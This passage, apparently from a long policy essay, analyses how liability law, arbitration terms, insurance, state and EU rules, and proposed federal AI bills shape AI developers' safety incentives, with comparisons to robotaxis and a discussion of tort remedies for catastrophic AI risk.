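In the second phase, safety work and legal defence mostly call for the same measures. Arnold & Porter advise developers to show warnings at moments of heightened risk, repeat them during long sessions and enforce their safeguards consistently. They note that age checks, parental controls and usage limits "can serve both safety and litigation defense objectives". A developer can use this defence only if it has the safeguards in place. However, people may not use a safeguard designed to impress a jury, as Instagram's break reminders showed.

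Arnold & Porter's advice on another theory could have the opposite effect. Some plaintiffs argue that companies took on a duty to protect users when they set up safety teams and publicly stressed users' well-being. The firm suggests answering that such statements were too general to be promises and that nobody relied on them. A court that treated every aspiration as a duty would give developers a reason to promise less, and perhaps to do less. But if only specific promises count, a developer can keep advertising a vague commitment to safety at no legal risk. A sensible middle course would be to hold developers to claims that a parent could check, such as that the app blocks a certain kind of conversation for children.

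Developers can also blame the user. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI attributed Adam's death partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and forbade users to get around its safety measures. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise the jury can at most treat it as shared fault. Michigan's statute is more favourable to developers because it counts use contrary to a warning as misuse. If a sentence in the terms is enough to defeat a claim, a developer can rely on it instead of a more expensive age check. The sentence achieves little where the jury asks what the company could foresee, because it shows that the company had thought about teenagers signing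 up without permission.

### Terms of use and arbitration

OpenAI's terms for American consumers have also included an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and a cap on its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees. If courts enforced both in injury cases, OpenAI's expected liability to its own users would be consistent across states but close to zero, and it would give the company almost no incentive to protect them.

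Character.AI has tried to move a family's case into arbitration. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced her case into arbitration under terms her son accepted at fifteen. She said those terms limited the company's liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100 or claiming that limit in her case.

Courts have several reasons to refuse to enforce arbitration agreements. Minors can cancel most contracts, and victims of a user's violence never signed the agreement. States disagree about whether an agreement also binds a dead user's relatives. Texas's Supreme Court held in 2009 that an arbitration agreement signed by the dead person binds the family's wrongful death claim, while Kentucky's held in 2012 that it does not. A Texas family could therefore have to arbitrate a claim that a Kentucky family could take to a jury.

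Liability caps are even weaker, because the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted presumes that limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. That presumption covers goods, so developers have another reason to call their chatbots services. Virginia law, which hurt the family in the earlier hypothetical, would probably help them here, because the state's Supreme Court held in 1992 that people cannot waive liability for future personal injuries.

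OpenAI does not appear to have tried to send the Raines to arbitration, perhaps partly to avoid bad publicity. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate his claim over his wife's death at a Florida resort because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument within days of the news reports. Courts can also refuse to order arbitration in commercial disputes. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users to arbitrate their antitrust claims, though he dismissed the antitrust claim itself (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

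### Insurance

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's reason to be careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If an insurer charged the ten-state firm a flat premium and paid all its claims, the safeguard would save the firm nothing. If the premium fell in line with expected claims, the firm would save the same $36 million a year as an uninsured firm.

Many insurers are instead trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions that let insurers drop coverage for injuries connected with generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them. These exclusions matter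 most to businesses that put a chatbot on their website or build an app on another company's model. Those businesses might demand that the developer provide better safety evidence or promise to cover their losses.

The largest developers have some insurance, but little compared with the claims against them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks, a figure that some of the newspaper's sources disputed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money for settlements. Oregon alone is demanding about $2 billion from OpenAI. An uninsured developer with plenty of money bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to prevent them, but a small one may go bankrupt instead.

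Insurers price ordinary business policies by state, so a shop in a state with strict courts can pay more, but there is no public sign that they do this for AI developers. A company with users everywhere normally negotiates one insurance programme for its whole business, with a premium that averages the risk across strict and lenient courts. A developer therefore doesn't lower its premium by making its product safer in only one state.

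Insurers could also require safeguards as a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance to companies that pass. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often regulate their customers' conduct better than governments can, because they have money at stake and data on claims. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually do much less to regulate conduct, since customers can switch to a less demanding competitor and insurers often do not know which precautions work.

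The sceptics seem right about chatbots so far. An insurer needs a record of claims to estimate how much an age check or a crisis referral reduces losses, and no chatbot injury case has produced a verdict. Most payments so far have been made in confidential settlements like Character.AI's, so developers that settle early also withhold the figures an insurer would need to reward them for being safer.

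Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, while Delaware does. A developer ordered to pay punitive damages in San Francisco would probably have to use its own funds, even if its insurance policy covers them.

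## Do AI developers choose where to release products by legal risk?

AI developers keep some products out of particular countries and US states. In the documented cases, they were responding to statutes and regulators, and in one case to a court's injunction, but never to a jury's verdict. One reason is that leaving a place frees a company from local regulations but does much less to protect it from lawsuits by people who have already been hurt.

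### Ways to limit a release

A developer can stay out of a place altogether, launch there later than elsewhere, offer a local version, or just switch off one feature or exclude one age group. A full block is the cheapest to carry out, because the developer's servers only have to refuse requests from certain internet addresses. Its main cost is lost customers. A delay loses fewer customers but gives competitors time to sign them up. A local version does not need a new model, since the developer can change the filters and instructions around the existing one, but staff have to retest every version whenever the model changes.

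Developers also have to follow each place's rules. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that passed such laws in 2026. Some require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI, while others require hourly reminders for minors. Developers should probably adopt both rules nationwide, since an extra reminder costs almost nothing. As the geofencing arithmetic showed, a local version becomes attractive only when a safeguard is expensive to run or drives users away.

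Location checks are also unreliable. Services usually infer a person's location from their internet address, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi, the Mississippi Free Press interviewed six users there. Four used a VPN to get in, and another found that the app worked on mobile data but not on Wi-Fi. Fortune (2025) described online guides that teach Europeans how to reach blocked AI tools such as OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Many people also use a model through another company's app, and the developer may then see only the internet address of the app's server.

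Blocking users in a state may help a developer argue that the state's courts lack jurisdiction over it, even if some users get around the block. People in that state could still sue in the developer's home state.

### AI products withheld or changed

The broadest evidence concerns Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of these 68 cases, most often data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

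Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the gap between them probably reflects how regulators applied those laws. The report suggests that EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because the rules became clearer. The report found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, but US export controls later led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and its restricted Mythos model.

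These attributions are tentative because they rely on public sources, including companies' own statements. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies hold products back to make a political point. Meta is the most open to this suspicion because it has delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. In July 2024 it said it would keep its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* notes that Meta did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Anyone can copy a downloadable model, so Meta relied on a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use it.

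Apple gave a more specific reason in June 2026, when it withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. It said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple gave no launch date. Chinese users also have to wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*).

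American states have had similar effects on smaller companies. When Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the therapy app Ash stopped people there from setting up a profile, telling them that the state was still working out its policy on such services (Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025)). Ash also urged them to complain to legislators that the law had banned its app but not general chatbots. Its rival Earkick stayed in Illinois and changed how it described itself (Fortune, 2025). This may have done nothing for safety, since new wording does not by itself change what a chatbot tells someone in distress. A chatbot can also satisfy Utah's rules, which require it to disclose that it is an AI, and still count as an illegal therapist in Illinois (Quartz, 2026).

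| Product | Place | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | EU | Withheld in 2024 and 2025 | Uncertainty over regulation |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | EU | Withheld in 2026, no launch date | Digital Markets Act |
| ChatGPT age prediction | EU | Delayed in 2026 | Local requirements |
| Ash | Illinois | Blocked in 2025 | State statute |
| Grok images of real people in underwear | Places where they are illegal | Feature blocked in January 2026 | Statutes and government pressure |
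| Grok images undressing Dutch residents | Netherlands | Banned in March 2026 | Court injunction |

### Grok and the Dutch injunction

In late December 2025 the social network X began letting users edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in 11 days Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The AP reported that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot and California opened an investigation.

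On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. In mid-January, according to a statement quoted by DW, the Grok account would stop, for all users, editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but X would block the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Lawyers for X and xAI later wrote, in a letter that appears in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), that by 20 January the companies had restricted images of real people in revealing clothes worldwide. If both statements are accurate, X limited the block to certain jurisdictions for less than a week.

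The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which fights online abuse, sued anyway. On 9 March it showed that Grok would still make a video of a real man undressing. On 26 March the court ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok could still produce the banned images (Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days of noncompliance.

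This is the clearest case of a court restricting an AI product by place, but the judge awarded no damages. Geofencing is a weak way to comply with the order because the order protects people according to where they live. X can estimate where a user is, but Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI therefore cannot offer the function anywhere. The order's wording does not go that far, but the argument may well be right in practice.

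Otherwise, courts have had little influence on where AI products are available. The closest example is Meta's threat to leave New Mexico, which it made after a jury award but over design changes that a judge might order.

### Websites that blocked whole states

Websites have left individual states more often than AI developers have, and their record helps show when a threat to leave is credible. In August 2025, Bluesky blocked Mississippi about a week after the US Supreme Court let the state's House Bill 1126 take effect. The law requires online services to check the age of everyone who opens an account and to get a parent's consent for minors.

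Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains that the company left the state because its small team could not spare the resources to build the required systems and it faced fines of up to $10,000 per user. With 10,000 users in the state, the fines could in theory reach $100 million, even if nobody was harmed. Mississippi has less than 1% of the US population, so Bluesky gave up little by leaving.

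Bluesky returned on 8 December, after 15 weeks, but only for adults. Users had to prove their age through an outside service, using a photo ID, a credit card or part of a social security number. Bluesky still refused to track children or build a parental consent system, and excluding minors was a cheaper way to comply than serving them. Character.AI similarly ended open-ended chats for under-18s, but it did so everywhere.

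In September 2025 Bluesky agreed to check ages as South Dakota and Wyoming require, while still blocking Mississippi over its age-check law (EFF (2025)). It already complied with Britain's narrower rules. The blogging site Dreamwidth also blocked Mississippi. Bloomberg Law's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reports that Dreamwidth called the block temporary, but it is unclear whether the site has since returned.

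Large platforms stayed without complying. By early December 2025, Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X had not introduced the checks, and Meta said it was assessing its options while the law went through the courts. These companies have the resources to wait for a ruling, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had already written that the law was probably unconstitutional. The law therefore drove away two small services, while Instagram, where the scammers had found Montgomery, still lacked the required checks.

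Pornography sites have stayed away much longer. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has blocked users in a growing number of states since 2023 and does not appear to have returned to most of them. It said its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% when it checked ages there, so it had little left to lose by leaving. Many of those users probably went to sites that ignore the rules. Reason's *More Age Verification Fallout* (2025) describes the same problem in Britain, where sites that broke the law gained visitors.

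A threat to leave a market is most credible when the market is small and compliance costs about the same regardless of the number of users. An AI start-up with one specialised app could easily be in that position, as Ash was. OpenAI, which is based in California, seems very unlikely to leave that state.

### Where driverless taxis operate

Location matters far more to a driverless taxi company than to a chatbot developer. The taxi company must prepare vehicles and depots for each city, it knows where every car is, and any crash happens on a local road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla have chosen among states with widely different rules.

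| | Arizona | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Open to driverless cars without a special approval process | State authorisation since May 2026, little before that | Up to seven permits from two agencies |
| Minimum insurance | Same as an ordinary car | Same as an ordinary car | $5 million |
| Limits on damages | Constitution forbids them | Punitive damages capped | None for product injuries |
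| Waymo | Driverless since 2020 | Austin in 2025, three more cities in 2026 | San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| Tesla | Ride-hailing permit in 2025 | Austin since June 2025 | Began in 2025 with human drivers |

Liability law does not seem to decide where robotaxi companies launch, since it would favour Texas over Arizona and California. Waymo began in Arizona, where the state cannot cap what a victim recovers, and built a large business in California, whose law is among the most generous to plaintiffs. In January 2026 it opened to the public in Miami, less than six months after a jury there ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over Autopilot.

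Permit rules explain where the companies operate much better than legal risk does. Legal Reader attributes both companies' choice of Austin to Texas's light rules, which also prevent cities from adding their own. Tesla has a simpler reason, since its headquarters and a large factory are there. Someone hurt by a Tesla taxi in Austin would also find it hard to sue outside Texas, because Tesla is based in the state where the crash happened, but nothing suggests that Tesla planned this. In California, Tesla lacked permission to carry passengers without a driver, so it offered a version of the service with an employee at the wheel.

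New York is an even clearer case. State law requires a human driver, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. Days later Waymo launched in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, initially in zones of 25 to 60 square miles (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026).

Market size can outweigh a difficult permit process. California has about 15% of the American ride-hailing market, according to the trade publication Movemnt, which helps explain why Waymo obtained every permit it needed there. Weather also shaped Waymo's early choices of city. Phoenix has little rain and no snow, and most of the company's first cities were warm, but Waymo now plans to open in London and Tokyo.

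State insurance minimums have little to do with what a company might owe, even where they differ widely. Arizona's minimum is $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for a crash (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A jury can award far more than any state's minimum, and Waymo could pay the excess itself.

A regulator can also stop a service much faster than a court. In October 2023, three weeks after a taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. According to press reports, the pedestrian received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, while General Motors had spent billions on Cruise.

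Liability may affect how the companies run their taxis more than where they run them. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that Waymo has avoided verdicts like Tesla's by accepting responsibility in advance for its driving system. Waymo concedes less than it seems to, because its taxis have no driver to blame. In Miami, Tesla could put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, George McGee. It loses that defence in every state once it runs cars without drivers.

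### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules dating from 1985. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or data loss caused by a defective product without having to prove carelessness. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so if a chatbot worsens a European user's delusions, that user may have a claim that would fail under New York's physical-injury rule.

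The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. It also remains responsible for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

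ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries but not for a customer's purely financial losses, and cites JPMorgan as a company that leaves such losses with the client. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), wants new legislation to fill the gap. The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about this, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

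The new rules will reach countries at different times because each member state has to pass its own law. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Compensation for pain and suffering will continue to vary between countries because the directive leaves it to national law.

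No large AI developer appears to have announced that it will withhold, delay or change a product because of the directive. Januschewsky, who builds his own software, calls the new liability more important for small Austrian developers than the EU's AI Act. He still plans to start testing his first app with outside users in mid-December, days after the rules take effect. Large developers may be adjusting contracts and testing without saying so, but keeping a product out of the EU would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people. Models already on sale stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them, but a developer that replaces its model every few months will soon be selling only models covered by the new rules.

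## Would one national rule give better safety incentives than many state rules?

The EU directive gives 27 countries one definition of a defective product. The United States has no federal rule on injuries from AI systems. Federal politicians have mostly tried to displace state statutes that tell developers what to publish, test or block, and a law that did so could leave injury suits almost unaffected.

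### The campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation creating a "uniform Federal policy framework" that would leave states' child safety protections alone, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can displace state law, so an executive order cannot do so by itself.

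The task force has a short public record. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since repealed. By June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) was describing the order's campaign as stalled in the courts. An administration proposal in July still singled out Colorado's repealed law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the department supported xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither suit concerned the general injury law that families rely on against OpenAI.

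The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 came closer to addressing injury suits. They urged Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalising" includes awarding damages, such a law could end the suits over the Florida State University shooting.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the legal research institute LawAI, the ban would have spared only generally applicable laws and replaced the rest with essentially nothing.

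Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more careful draft in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but not laws on how people use the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) quotes a passage that expressly exempted "laws of general applicability" and mentioned the common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. More than 200 state legislators from both parties still asked Congress to remove the override (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

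The sponsors introduced a narrower version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits, or report safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce laws protecting minors and general laws that do not target AI developers.

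Most negligence and product liability claims should therefore survive, but the bill does not name them. The Supreme Court held in *Bates* that a state "requirement" can include a duty that juries enforce through damages, and the FRONTIER Act bars any "other requirement" in its three areas. A developer sued for failing to warn the public of a catastrophic risk could argue that the claim amounts to a forbidden disclosure rule. The plaintiff would respond that the bill protects general laws, which is probably the better argument. But the car-safety statute in *Geier* also preserved common-law liability, and the Court still found that federal law displaced the airbag claim. Naming common-law claims in the bill would remove most of the doubt.

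The bill would have a smaller effect through negligence per se. If a state can no longer enforce its own audit law, an injured person probably cannot use a breach of that law to prove carelessness.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their systems to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it is unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the design duty.

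None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no progress on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee on 23 July, and all pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Axios predicted in June that Democrats would probably replace the bipartisan plan with their own framework if they won the House, which they have since done.

### A federal right to sue

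The AI LEAD Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced it with Republican Senator Josh Hawley as *S. 2937* (2025). It would define every AI system as a product and let individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Claims could rest on careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or strict liability. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced.

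The bill's design rules are less radical than its supporters and critics might suggest. As in Texas, a plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the bill makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-friendly group of state legislators. But the bill would also ban terms of use that waive rights, choose the forum or unreasonably limit liability, so OpenAI could not rely on its arbitration clause or $100 liability cap in injury cases.

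The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would therefore give the Virginia family in the earlier example a strict liability claim without taking anything away from the California family. It does not mention shared fault, limits on damages or punitive damages, which caused most of the differences between the four states in that example. Judges would have to decide whether to borrow each state's rules on those points or develop federal ones.

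The bill would also cover harm that happened before it passed, as long as the suit was filed afterward. That could help past victims, but developers cannot go back and redesign systems they have already released.

### Shields in the states

Developers have also sought protection from state legislatures. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have exempted frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage, if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, which does not appear to have passed.

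Illinois has less than 4% of the US population, so such a shield would have little effect on a developer's total expected liability, much like Michigan's immunity for drug makers. Californians could still sue in California. But if many states or Congress adopted the same shield, the effect would be large.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI regulation | Effect on injury suits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
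| December 2025 order | Justice Department challenges it in court | None directly | In force, few results |
| FRONTIER Act | Displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Most survive | In committee |
| Senate negotiations | Would override it | Unclear | No text by September |
| AI LEAD Act | Mostly leaves it alone | Adds a federal claim | In committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Adds a condition to publish safety reports | Blocks most claims over catastrophes | Apparently not passed |

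### The case for one rule

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a national standard would give developers clear rules and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Clear federal deadlines worked well for airbags. But a clear rule can be too weak, like the one that allowed lap-only seat belts, and a fixed rule for chatbots would become outdated much sooner than one for cars.

The AI LEAD Act would give developers less clarity than an airbag deadline gives carmakers, because jurors would still decide what "reasonable care" means. A national statute would not have prevented the conflicting outcomes from the two BMW juries, which applied the same state's law, or from the Tesla juries, which mostly heard different evidence.

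Uniform law would help more with cost-shifting. Justice Neely favoured West Virginia's plaintiffs partly because consumers elsewhere were paying, and Congress has no reason to do the same. Cost-shifting matters less for AI than for cars, since many plaintiffs sue in California, where the largest AI developers are based. If California's courts are too generous to plaintiffs, some of the cost falls on the state's own companies, workers and tax revenue.

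Firms would also spend less on choosing a court. If one federal statute had covered the Canadian, Lebanese and Floridian claims in San Francisco, OpenAI would have had little reason to worry about which state's law governed them, though Congress would have to say whether the statute covered injuries abroad. But lawyers also choose courts for their judges and juries. Johnson & Johnson went to bankruptcy courts in North Carolina and Texas to avoid juries, and a change in product liability law would not have stopped it. The AI LEAD Act might even increase spending on the choice of court, because plaintiffs could choose between a new federal claim and the existing state ones.

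Displacing state law also creates litigation. Carmakers litigated preemption for two decades, and Monsanto did so for years before winning in *Durnell*. The clearest savings came when Congress wrote precise limits, as in its 1994 cut-off for lawsuits over old aircraft and its 1986 compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

### The case for many rules

Lawsuits in different courts can uncover facts that a regulator would miss. The Miami trial revealed Tesla's mishandling of crash data, and the New Mexico and Los Angeles trials made Meta's internal research public. These facts came out because of litigation, not differences in the law, so suits under a federal law could uncover them too. A national liability shield would prevent such discoveries in court, because judges would dismiss the cases before the companies handed over documents. Whistleblowers are another source of facts, and the states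 used them in their October complaints against OpenAI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft included whistleblower protections, while the advocacy group ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Researchers can also learn from differences in state law by comparing states. They have learned little about safety this way, because manufacturers mostly sell the same product everywhere, as drug makers did despite their immunity in Michigan.

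A stronger argument is that a few strict states can raise safety across the country. The safeguards that AI developers added worldwide under local pressure support this argument well. If Congress had displaced state injury law in 2024, Character.AI would have had less reason to bar minors from open-ended chats.

The same mechanism also spreads mistakes, because a firm that sells one product everywhere tends to follow the strictest courts, whether or not they are right. Many state rules can therefore produce a single national result that no one chose. For example, lawsuits that mostly failed helped remove Bendectin, a probably safe drug, from the whole country.

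That weakens the claim that variation among states limits the damage from a bad rule, but the claim still has some merit. Michigan's immunity covered about 3% of Americans, while *Mensing* and *Durnell* blocked warning claims in every state.

### One rule can be strict or lenient

A uniform rule can raise or lower safety. In the ten-state example, the product injures 100 people a year at a cost of $2 million each, a $30 million safeguard would prevent 60 of those injuries, and only three states make the firm pay. The table compares that situation with six national rules, excluding legal costs.

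| Rule | Payments without the safeguard | Payments with it | Does the firm build it? | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strict states | $60m | $24m | Yes | 40 |
| National shield | $0 | $0 | No | 100 |
| National cap at half the harm | $30m | $12m | No | 100 |
| National floor at half the harm | $130m | $52m | Yes | 40 |
| National strict liability | $200m | $80m | Yes | 40 |
| Standard of care that requires the safeguard | $200m | $0 | Yes | 40 |
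| Standard of care that does not | $0 | $0 | No | 100 |

A cap limits the three strict states to making the firm pay for half of each injury and leaves the other seven unchanged. A floor makes the seven lenient states charge for half, while the strict states still charge for the full injury. The cap leads the firm to drop the safeguard, whereas the floor more than doubles its incentive to build it.

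Legal spending widens the gap. If spending $10 million on lawyers again halves the firm's payments, the firm drops the safeguard under the present mix of state rules but keeps it under the floor, under national strict liability, and under the standard that requires the safeguard.

A standard of care has the widest range of results, because they depend on what the standard requires. If Congress required crisis referrals but not age checks, and protected every developer that complied, developers would have a strong reason to add the referrals and no legal reason to add age checks. The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem. Under the bill, breaking a safety regulation would make a system defective, while obeying one would count in the developer's favour without settling the case. A national shield can work when something else protects the public, as FDA licensing and a compensation fund do for vaccines.

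### Harm too large for a lawsuit

Liability does not work well for a catastrophe under either one national rule or many state rules, because a judgment would come too late and the developer could not pay it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better when injurers cannot pay in full or may escape suit, and that liability works better when firms know more about the risk than regulators do. All of those conditions seem to hold for the most advanced AI.

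In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face considerable exposure to liability under state injury law, especially if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. They also found it very uncertain how courts would apply the old rules, for example when a criminal misuses a model. That uncertainty could encourage care if developers believe that more precautions will reliably help them in court.

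Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected liability is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would be worthwhile for society, because it would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $50 million.

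In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to close this gap. When a system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer had taken. The developer would pay for that risk through these smaller cases, while it still had money. If the system in the example causes five such incidents a year, each with $2 million of ordinary damages, spreading the missing $900 million across them adds $180 million in punitive damages to each. A safeguard that halved both the incidents and the catastrophic risk would save the developer about $505 million a year, so the developer would pay for the safeguard.

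Weil would give larger awards for incidents where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. Otherwise, a developer might patch only the minor failures that lead to lawsuits.

Weil's proposal faces a serious legal obstacle. An award of $180 million would be 90 times the compensation, and under *State Farm* the Supreme Court would rarely allow ten times or more. At nine times, the punitive damages in the example would total only $90 million a year, and the safeguard would save the developer about $100 million, a third of what the safeguard costs. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much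 more harm. But the potential harm in that case was to the party that sued, not to the whole population.

State law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or something close to it, a condition Weil wants to drop. Michigan generally forbids them, so a warning sign there would cost the developer almost nothing extra. This proposal would work better as a federal statute than as fifty state ones.

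Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate. They do, but a regulator can hire specialists and revise its figure, while two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. These differences would matter less if the juries' estimates were right on average, but nobody can check whether they are.

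Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that grows with their systems' dangerous capabilities. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also favours compulsory insurance but would cap developers' liability, as American law does for nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy insurance and pay into a shared pool after a major accident, which gives each of them a reason to care how safely the others operate. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they use the example of cybersecurity to argue that insurers often lack the data to tell which precautions work. That objection seems stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary chatbot injuries, because insurers have no past catastrophe claims to learn from.

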